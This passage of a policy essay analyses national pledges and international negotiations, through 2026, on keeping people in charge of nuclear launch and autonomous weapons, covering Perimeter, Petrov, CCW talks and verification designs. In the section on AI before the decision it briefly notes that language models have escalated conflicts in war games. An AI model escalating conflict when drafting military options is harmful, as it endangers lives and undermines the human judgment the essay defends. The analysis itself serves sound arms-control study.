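The Trump administration has largely kept the American position. Its May 2026 report to the NPT conference promised to always keep a human "in the loop", both in informing the president and in carrying out a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions. Having one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the new wording but not the old. The Pentagon does not plan another review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*.

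Russia has made its promise separately. Its 2026 report says, in an unofficial translation, that people's involvement and judgment have "a decisive role" in nuclear matters, with strict oversight by the top leadership. That wording does not rule out a role for AI as well. The promise is probably not a new concession, since much of the report repeats existing policy, as *Messages from Moscow* points out. Russia also opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The NPT conference did not turn these separate pledges into a common one, because it ended without consensus (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*).

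In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called for human beings to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to stay under human control. Xi repeated the call for human control of AI at the White House in September 2026, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

Two months later the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A nuclear launch is surely a major operation, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who types in coordinates chosen by a program is still involved. *Trump and Xi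 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeat that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks, but do not mention AI. The leaders set no date for the dialogue, and Putin said nobody would have to comply with the summit's decisions, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026).

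The table compares which steps each commitment reserves for people. The entries are judgments about the wording.

| Commitment | Informing the leader | Deciding | Carrying out the order | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | Yes | Unclear | None |
| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | No | Takes it for granted | Yes | Policy statement in a law |
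| US report, 2026 | Yes, loosely | Yes | Yes, loosely | None |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | No | Yes | Unclear | A ban, if it becomes law |
| Russian report, 2026 | Unclear | "Decisive role" | Unclear | None |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 (Bessent's account) | Unclear | "Involved" | Unclear | None |

### Why most nuclear powers can afford to wait

A country gives up little by banning automatic launch if it can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Suppose it has 400 warheads in silos and 640 on submarines at sea that no enemy can find. A surprise attack that destroyed every silo would leave the 640 at sea, enough to devastate the attacker, so the president could wait an hour, or a day, to find out what had happened. An automatic system would save minutes the country does not need and add a new way to start a war by mistake.

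Suppose a country faces a 0.10% yearly chance of deliberate nuclear attack, and automatic launch would cut it to 0.08% by making retaliation more certain. If the system also had a 0.05% yearly chance of launching by mistake, the total risk of nuclear war would rise from 0.10% to 0.13%. But automation could lower the total risk for a country whose weapons an enemy could mostly destroy on the ground. If it cut that country's risk of attack from 1% to 0.5%, the total would fall from 1% to 0.55%, even with the same accident rate. These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for restraint depends on how well a country's weapons would survive a first strike.

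Cheating by secretly automating nuclear launch is even less useful. Automatic retaliation deters only an enemy who knows about it, so a state that hid such a system would bear the risk of accidents without deterring anyone. Secretly autonomous drones, by contrast, could win a battle by surprise. A state planning its own first strike does not need automatic launch either, because it chooses when to attack.

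The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), which followed three years of talks among experts from the five powers, describes China as the most exposed. China relies on mobile land-based launchers, which AI might help an enemy find. The institute thinks this matters less for the other four, which rely more on submarines. That is doubtful for Russia, which also has many land-based missiles.

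If an enemy can find and destroy 90% of a country's 100 mobile launchers, ten survive. At 98%, only two survive, and the country would need 500 launchers to keep ten. The institute warns that fear of such losses could lead states to build larger arsenals or use their weapons earlier in a crisis. Limiting AI's role in launch decisions would not prevent either, because militaries could still use AI to search for launchers. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) therefore assesses the threat to retaliatory forces separately from the use of AI in nuclear command.

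### Short warning and strikes on leaders

Waiting is harder for a state that thinks it must launch its missiles before they are hit. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Suppose sensors need 2 minutes to detect the launch, staff need 6 to assess it and reach the president, and crews need 5 to receive and carry out an order. That leaves 17 minutes for the decision. If the missile came from a submarine near the coast and took only 12 minutes to arrive, the president would have no time to decide, because the other steps take 13.

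AI that did the assessment in 1 minute instead of 6 would leave the president 4 minutes in the submarine case. The Future of Life Institute accepts that faster analysis can give people more time, but warns that if both sides use the speed to act sooner, neither gains time and both may hand more of the decision to software. Short warning time is therefore a reason to want faster advice or weapons that can survive an attack. It is a reason for automatic launch only if a state cannot get enough of either.

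A strike on the leaders is a different problem, because surviving submarines are useless if nobody has the authority to order them to fire. In Britain, each prime minister writes sealed letters telling the commanders of the missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and a commander would still have to carry out the instructions. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces instead calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not mention a computer, so "automatic" may mean that officers have standing orders.

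### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, better known as the "Dead Hand". The better-documented version of how it worked includes people, although according to legend a computer would sense that nuclear weapons had destroyed Moscow and launch everything that was left, with no person involved. Much of what outsiders know comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet rocket-forces officer who worked on the system, and from the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed him and other veterans.

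By their account, the leadership would activate Perimeter in a crisis. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, tremors and radiation. If they detected explosions and the system could not reach the General Staff, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command missiles, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces. The military tested the system in November 1984 and put it into service in 1985. Hoffman reports that the designers also considered a fully automatic version, which the Soviet leadership rejected.

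In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Its present design is secret, and there is no good public evidence that AI has replaced the crew.

Perimeter, as documented, would probably meet the requirement for a separate human act, because nothing launches if the crew does nothing. It is less clear whether the crew could make a real decision. They would have little time and nobody to call, and they would know only what the sensors reported. They might also feel that the leaders had already made the choice by activating the system.

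Yarynich nevertheless considered Perimeter a safeguard, because Soviet leaders who trusted it to retaliate even if they died had less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. His reasoning extends the argument about survivable weapons to the people who command them. It is plausible, but it depends on Perimeter's crew and sensors not mistaking a false alarm for an attack.

### AI before the decision

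A limit on launch decisions leaves most of nuclear command open to AI. The Nautilus Institute's *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* lists detection, warning, attack characterisation and planning among the critical functions of nuclear command systems. Characterising an attack means working out its size, origin and likely targets. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that early-warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

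A leader sees only a summary of all this. Suppose the screen shows 200 missiles, 14 minutes to impact, 98% confidence and three possible responses. The leader makes the decision, but software may have produced every fact and option on the screen. Language models have escalated conflicts in war games, which is one reason to be careful about letting one draft the responses.

It would also be very hard to know whether "98%" was right. Scharre pointed out to Rodriguez that developers can test image-recognition software on real objects and self-driving cars on real roads, but nobody has training data for a surprise nuclear attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate how likely such an attack was, using indicators such as American blood-bank stocks and the whereabouts of senior officials. People were involved throughout, but the KGB judged its agents by how much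 they reported, so the agents supplied bogus data that made the forecast worse.

AI may soon have a larger role in planning too. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon intends to emphasize tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes more in its nuclear guidance. Staff would then have to prepare more options, perhaps against mobile forces, and would probably want software to help.

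### What Petrov's judgment depended on

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack, but he reported a false alarm. He had a "funny feeling" about the warning and reasoned that a real American attack would not begin with only five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

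A false report of an attack from Petrov would have used up some of the few minutes leaders had to decide and made a disastrous mistake more likely. But Rodriguez's claim that it would almost certainly have triggered retaliation is probably too strong. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors could have waited for ground radars, which detected no missiles.

A rough calculation shows how much Petrov's reasoning added. Suppose a real attack happens on one night in 10,000 and a false alarm on one night in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the odds of a real attack are 1 to 10, or about 9%. Now suppose that only one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The odds fall to 1 to 250, or 0.4%. A program could do the same calculation, but someone would have to think in advance to ask whether a real attack would begin with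 so few missiles, and give the program sensible numbers.

Petrov had reasons for doubt that did not come from the satellites. He knew what an attack would probably look like, and he knew the warning system was new and unreliable. He also had a few minutes to think and enough authority to report his own conclusion. He later said that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack, so the outcome depended partly on who was on duty.

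AI could remove the independence that made his check useful. Suppose satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one night in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both would give false alarms on the same night only once in a million nights. If a single program interprets both, and misreads both on one night in 10,000, joint false alarms become about 100 times as common. An officer who saw only the program's conclusion would have no separate radar reading to check it against. The Future of Life Institute recommends a second source of information wherever AI helps to detect threats, and an air gap (physical separation) between the launch system and the software that gives warnings and advice.

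People remember Petrov because he was right, but his case alone can't establish how often officers catch false alarms. Another officer might dismiss a warning of a real attack. If the country's nuclear forces can survive a first strike, it can still retaliate after the first warheads land. A country that must launch within minutes or lose its weapons takes a greater risk by letting an officer dismiss a warning.

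### Promises that nobody inspects

None of these commitments comes with inspections. The Arms Control Association says that the main nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into practice or enforce it. Verification would be especially hard here, because evidence that a launch needs a particular person's approval could reveal to an enemy whom to kill and which communication links to cut. In the 2022 working paper, the three governments also say that they do not aim their nuclear weapons at any other state's territory, another promise that outsiders cannot confirm.

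For now the limit depends on self-interest, which is fairly strong in this case. Leaders want nuclear weapons to always work when they give the order and never to go off when they don't. Scharre calls this the "always/never dilemma". Automatic launch might help with "always", but it makes "never" much harder to guarantee. A rival's decision to automate would not be a good reason to do the same, because a second automatic system would add another source of accidents without making the first any safer.

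Leaders' self-interest protects their own decision from automation better than it protects the steps around it. A leader who distrusts the generals, as Xi appears to, may want fewer people who can refuse an order, and could automate the launch crews while still controlling the decision. Leaders may also welcome AI that gives them faster warnings, and each improvement may make them less willing to doubt it. After 20 years without a false alarm, they might consider an officer who questioned the system less reliable than the system itself.

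The incentive to wait would weaken most if AI or better sensors made submarines and mobile launchers easy to find. It would also weaken if governments began to treat small nuclear weapons as useful on the battlefield. An army that wanted to use one against a moving column would face the same pressure to act quickly as an army with conventional drones, and could no longer rely on having an hour to decide.

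## International agreements and the institutions they would need

Leaders have selfish reasons to keep people in charge of a nuclear launch. Those reasons are weaker for conventional weapons, so keeping AI advisory in their use would depend more on an international agreement. The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. Its parties added their most recent protocol in 2003. In November 2026 they met in Geneva for a review conference that many governments hoped would open negotiations on a treaty covering autonomous weapons.

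### What the review conference decided

The conference gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of guidelines. According to Jurist, the parties put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the experts finish drafting.

From 2024 to 2026 the experts could formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument", which the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* describes as a carefully crafted formula. They can now write the whole text. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it a non-committal process that gives both countries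 a veto over binding rules. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for such rules, but the description is accurate, since no state has promised to accept whatever the experts produce.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of the next two years (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. Jurist makes the weaker claim that the same 98 supported one or were open to negotiating one.

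Russia and the United States gave different reasons for resisting. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a September preparatory meeting, records Russia's usual position that existing law is sufficient. The American delegate asked for several more years of expert work on how existing law applies. Jurist reports that at the conference the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions.

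Other governments also had reservations. India warned against stigmatising new technology and said states "inhabit different security realities". Türkiye opposed any binding instrument and any duty to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript of the experts' final week. China asked only for a mandate everyone could accept, which left it free to support almost any outcome.

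### How consensus decided the outcome

Any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision. If 127 of them would accept a rule of strength 6 on a ten-point scale and one would accept nothing above 2, the result is 2, the same as if all 128 had wanted 2. This is why a clear majority for negotiations early in the week had so little effect.

Løvold describes how the text weakened during the last night. The majority first gave up its demand for a protocol and offered an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 they were gone.

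Treaty supporters could also have vetoed the weaker text, but if the talks had collapsed they would have had no mandate at all, while Russia was content to have no new rules. The state that minds failure least therefore has the most influence over the wording, and it will have the same advantage in 2028.

Vetoes can also stop a meeting before substantive discussion begins. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference. Two years earlier, it refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the parties' annual meeting without restrictions on observers, so the parties met informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

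Several governments still prefer consensus. South Korea's delegate argued that the rules will work only if all the major states take part. Majority voting would have produced a stronger text in Geneva, but Russia and the United States could have refused to join the treaty.

### What the draft rules cover

The experts' draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), covers autonomous weapons but does not mention decision-support software that recommends targets to people. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Maven and Lavender would be outside the rules, however little time officers spent on each approval. The draft's call for states to reduce automation bias applies only to autonomous weapons, where people have the fewest recommendations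 to approve.

The word "combination" broadens the definition. If a program in a command post assigns targets to hundreds of drones without human approval, the program and the drones together seem to meet it. That would close the loophole that worried Bondar and Mande at CSIS.

The experts revised the definition before they adopted their report on 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, a Patriot battery would count as an autonomous weapon even in manual mode, and inspectors would not need to know which mode the crew was using. It is less clear whether a drone is "capable" of attacking alone if an engineer would first have to install an update.

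Like the US directive, in den Bosch held that staff have chosen their targets when they identify a particular formation, but not when they approve a whole class of targets.

However, the draft bans only those autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. For the rest, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for example through limits on the area, duration and number of attacks. A drone that searches a valley for tanks for an hour could comply, so the text would not restrict AI to an advisory role even if all 128 parties made it binding.

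The December draft said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. This was one of the provisions deleted in September. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before the report's adoption, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, explains that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" might have weakened duties that states already have.

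The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to go further. It recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A tank meets that test, but a house that fighters are using does not. This proposal is close to the narrower version of the advisory-only limit, but it would still let software select and attack a tank with a crew inside.

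### What other agreements oblige anyone to do

Governments have also produced a series of resolutions and declarations on military AI. The table states what each requires.

| Text | Who supported it | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| CCW decision, November 2026 | 128 parties, by consensus | Experts must try to write an instrument by 2028 |
| Resolution on autonomous weapons, UN First Committee, October 2026 | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | Nothing; it calls on the CCW to "advance to negotiations" |
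| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 on military AI, December 2024 | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstaining | The Secretary-General had to collect states' views |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states, without China or Russia | Nothing in law; supporters promise testing, training, senior oversight and a way to switch systems off |
| Responsible AI in the Military Domain summit, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present | Nothing in law |
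| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | The United States and China, by Bessent's account | Unknown, because neither has published agreed wording |

The five votes against the October resolution came from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The 163 in favour show broad support for talks, but a government can vote for "an instrument" and later accept only guidelines.

The 2023 declaration is the most useful of these texts for decision support because it applies to military AI in general and explicitly mentions decision-support systems, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The understanding between Trump and Xi could matter more, since it involves the two strongest military powers. Their governments could begin by publishing the same sentence in English and Chinese, so that both militaries know what "involved" means.

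At the September meeting, the American delegate proposed, as a confidence-building measure, that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law of war to autonomous weapons. Such measures reduce mistrust without limiting any weapon. They help when each state would show restraint if it trusted the others to do the same (an assurance game), but achieve little when each state does better by abandoning restraint whatever the others do (a prisoner's dilemma).

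### Scope and exceptions

A working agreement would need several parts that the current texts lack, starting with a rule that still applies as technology changes. The submarine rule of 1936 was weakened because it never defined a merchant ship. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids that kind of gap by covering every toxic chemical unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, in suitable amounts. A new nerve agent is therefore illegal as a weapon as soon as it is invented. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has applied this test since 1997. An agreement on AI could similarly forbid any attack that software triggers unless a person has separately approved the target, whatever the software or weapon, and then list the exceptions.

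An agreement to keep military AI advisory would need an exception for last-second missile defence, but states would widen a vague one. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited its exception to 100 interceptors at each of two sites per superpower, reduced to one site in 1974, and a joint Standing Consultative Commission dealt with doubts about compliance. An agreement on AI could let the defences of listed ships, bases and cities fire automatically at uncrewed weapons that come within 10 km. A 100 km radius would cover a hundred times the area, and a ship near the coast could use it to attack drones over a neighbour's towns.

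### Declarations and inspectors

A state that watches its rival fly thousands of drones in an exercise may not know whether this is routine training or preparation for a breakout. Under the Vienna Document, European and North American states, including Russia, agreed to exchange data on their forces every year and to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe ran the exchange. States with armed drones could likewise declare their control consoles, every weapon with an automatic mode, and any exercise above an agreed number of drones.

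The Vienna Document also shows how states avoid such duties. It exempts exercises that begin without warning to the troops involved, and Russia held large "snap" exercises under that exemption. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document to ask Russia to explain its forces near the border. Russia should have answered within 48 hours but did not. The request could not prevent the invasion, but Russia's failure to answer was a warning sign.

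An agreement on AI would need an inspection body, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks, to hold the sealed records, choose samples and send teams. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a good model because of its voting rule. When one member requests a surprise inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41 members of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An accused state needs 31 votes to block an inspection, whereas it could block one alone under the consensus practice of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

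That rule is untested, and a great power might refuse to join a body that could outvote it. Two rivals could instead allow each other a fixed number of inspections a year that neither can refuse, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the INF Treaty.

### Incident inquiries and a hotline

After a suspected autonomous attack, someone credible has to examine the wreckage before the evidence disappears. The December draft leaves this to "effective internal mechanisms", meaning that each state investigates its own forces. The Pentagon's long silence about the school in Minab suggests that outsiders might learn little from such investigations.

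Investigators of chemical attacks in Syria had more independence, but one state was able to end their mandate. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint team with the OPCW to identify those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The OPCW's members then voted 82 to 24 to let their own organisation name perpetrators. An inquiry team for autonomous weapons should therefore have a permanent mandate that no single state can end. It would also need the right to collect a weapon's wreckage within days, with experts from both sides present when it examines the weapon's memory.

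A hotline helps governments handle accidents, such as two groups of drones that start shooting near a disputed reef. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline helps only if both sides answer, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

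A telephone call may also be too slow for a fight that lasts a minute. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, American and Soviet naval officers agreed in advance on signals and on manoeuvres to avoid, and they then met every year to review what had gone wrong. Rivals with armed drones could similarly agree on a stop signal that makes both groups withdraw and hold fire for 30 minutes. The signal would work only in peacetime, since in a war the losing side would send it to save its drones.

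### Responses, revision and withdrawal

An inquiry would also make a false alarm less likely to end the limit. If there were a 1% chance of a false alarm each month and retaliation were permanent, the limit would have a 70% chance of collapsing within ten years. An inquiry that caught nine in ten false alarms would cut the monthly risk to 0.1% and the ten-year risk to about 11% (1 − 0.999^120).

Under a graduated response, the accused state would have 48 hours to explain and a week to admit inspectors. If it refused, its rival could suspend the limit for the same type of mission for 90 days. A state under autonomous attack could respond in kind at once, because a three-day breakout would be over before the inspectors arrived.

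World Trade Organization (WTO) judges have done something similar in trade disputes, where a country may retaliate only in proportion to the harm it has suffered. But a single state can disable the WTO's appeals process, because members appoint appeal judges by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear an appeal. An agreement on AI would need a way to fill vacancies without every member's consent.

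The agreement would also need regular revision, because its cryptography will age and drones will improve. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a useful procedure for this. Expert panels report on the technology, and a two-thirds vote can speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already controls. The change then binds every party without new ratification. Governments would probably accept this procedure for technical annexes, such as the approved hash functions or the maximum number of approvals per officer per hour. Few would let a vote change which attacks need a person's approval.

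The last part is notice before withdrawal, which gives a rival time to prepare. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed to give only one more day's notice. A new agreement could require six months' notice, restart the notice period whenever a state suspends its notice, and continue inspections until the last day.

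### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters of a strict rule could leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves. Løvold thinks serious states now have to look elsewhere. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, is a precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013. Within a week its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

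The best argument for this route is that no opponent could weaken the wording. The treaty could require a person to approve every attack, and it could cover decision support too. It could also forbid members from exporting parts for autonomous weapons or helping an ally use them, which would put some pressure on countries that had not joined. Such countries sometimes join later. China abstained in the 2013 vote on the Arms Trade Treaty and joined in 2020.

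But the treaty would restrain the states that face the least pressure to automate. Inspectors would have no access to American, Russian or Israeli drones, and members would get no assurance about the rivals they fear. Finland and the Baltic states have just left the landmine treaty because of Russia, so they would be unlikely to give up another weapon that Russia was free to use. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also warned that separate forums could deepen divisions.

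### A narrow deal between the United States and China

Two powers with similar forces can threaten each other with retaliation in kind, a deterrent that a treaty of willing states cannot provide. They also have fewer definitions to agree on. Washington and Beijing could start with a single promise that neither will attack the other's crewed ships and aircraft in the western Pacific unless a person approves each target. Automatic missile defence could continue, because it fires at uncrewed weapons. The promise would also reduce the risk that a drone's mistake starts a war.

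But a quick victory is most plausible in that region, and neither side could rely on inspections once a war over Taiwan had begun. If the United States supplied Taiwan with drones that choose their own targets, China would accuse it of evading its promise under the deal. A ban on such transfers would weaken Taiwan's defence, and Congress would probably oppose it.

Neither China nor the United States has shown much interest in inspections. China reveals little about its military, and the United States recently voted against a resolution that only called for negotiations. A deal with declarations, a hotline and naval rules could realistically be reached sooner than one that requires sealed records.

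### Matching national declarations

Each government could also announce its own limit and say that it will keep the limit as long as its rival keeps a similar one. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar steps eight days later. The two governments removed thousands of weapons from deployment without a treaty, which would have taken years to negotiate.

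The main advantage of a declaration is speed, and it can also be more precise than anything 128 states would accept. A president could set out the rule, its exceptions and the conditions for suspending it on one page, and order the armed forces to comply the same day.

The next president could cancel it just as quickly. Bush and Gorbachev were also giving up weapons that had lost most of their use as the Cold War ended, and because nobody inspected the results, American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised. In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles against satellites, and dozens of countries followed. That precedent is also limited, because a destroyed satellite leaves debris that radars can track, while a missing human approval leaves no such evidence.

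Declarations suit rules that rivals can see being followed, such as giving notice of large exercises, and rules that each side would want to keep anyway. A declaration alone that AI will stay advisory in the hunt for mobile launchers under jamming would give a rival very little reason to feel safe.

### States and armed groups outside the deal

Suppose the United States and China agree on a limit, and three other states each have a 10% chance per year of fielding drones that choose their own targets. The chance that none of the three does so within five years is 0.9^15, or about 21%. A deal that lapsed as soon as any of them fielded such drones would therefore probably end within five years.

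The two powers could avoid this by applying the limit only to attacks on each other. If Russia used autonomous drones against American forces, the United States could then respond in kind and still keep its promise to China. But American crews would gain experience in fighting without approvals, and Chinese planners would know that the same drones could be used against China. This would shorten the response window even if neither side cheated.

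Armed groups rarely have anything that a state could inspect, and many would ignore a threat of retaliation in kind. The computers that guide autonomous drones are cheap, and anyone can copy the software. In 2004, Security Council resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of such groups. The Council could do the same for autonomous weapons, though export controls would not stop all trade in parts this cheap. Persuasion sometimes works, as when the Swiss organisation Geneva Call obtained pledges from dozens of armed groups to stop using anti-personnel mines.

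Even if an armed group has autonomous drones, a state still has little reason to give up human approval of its own attacks. It mainly needs to shoot those drones down, which the exception for incoming uncrewed weapons allows. When it strikes back at the workshop that built them, it usually has time for an officer to look at the target.
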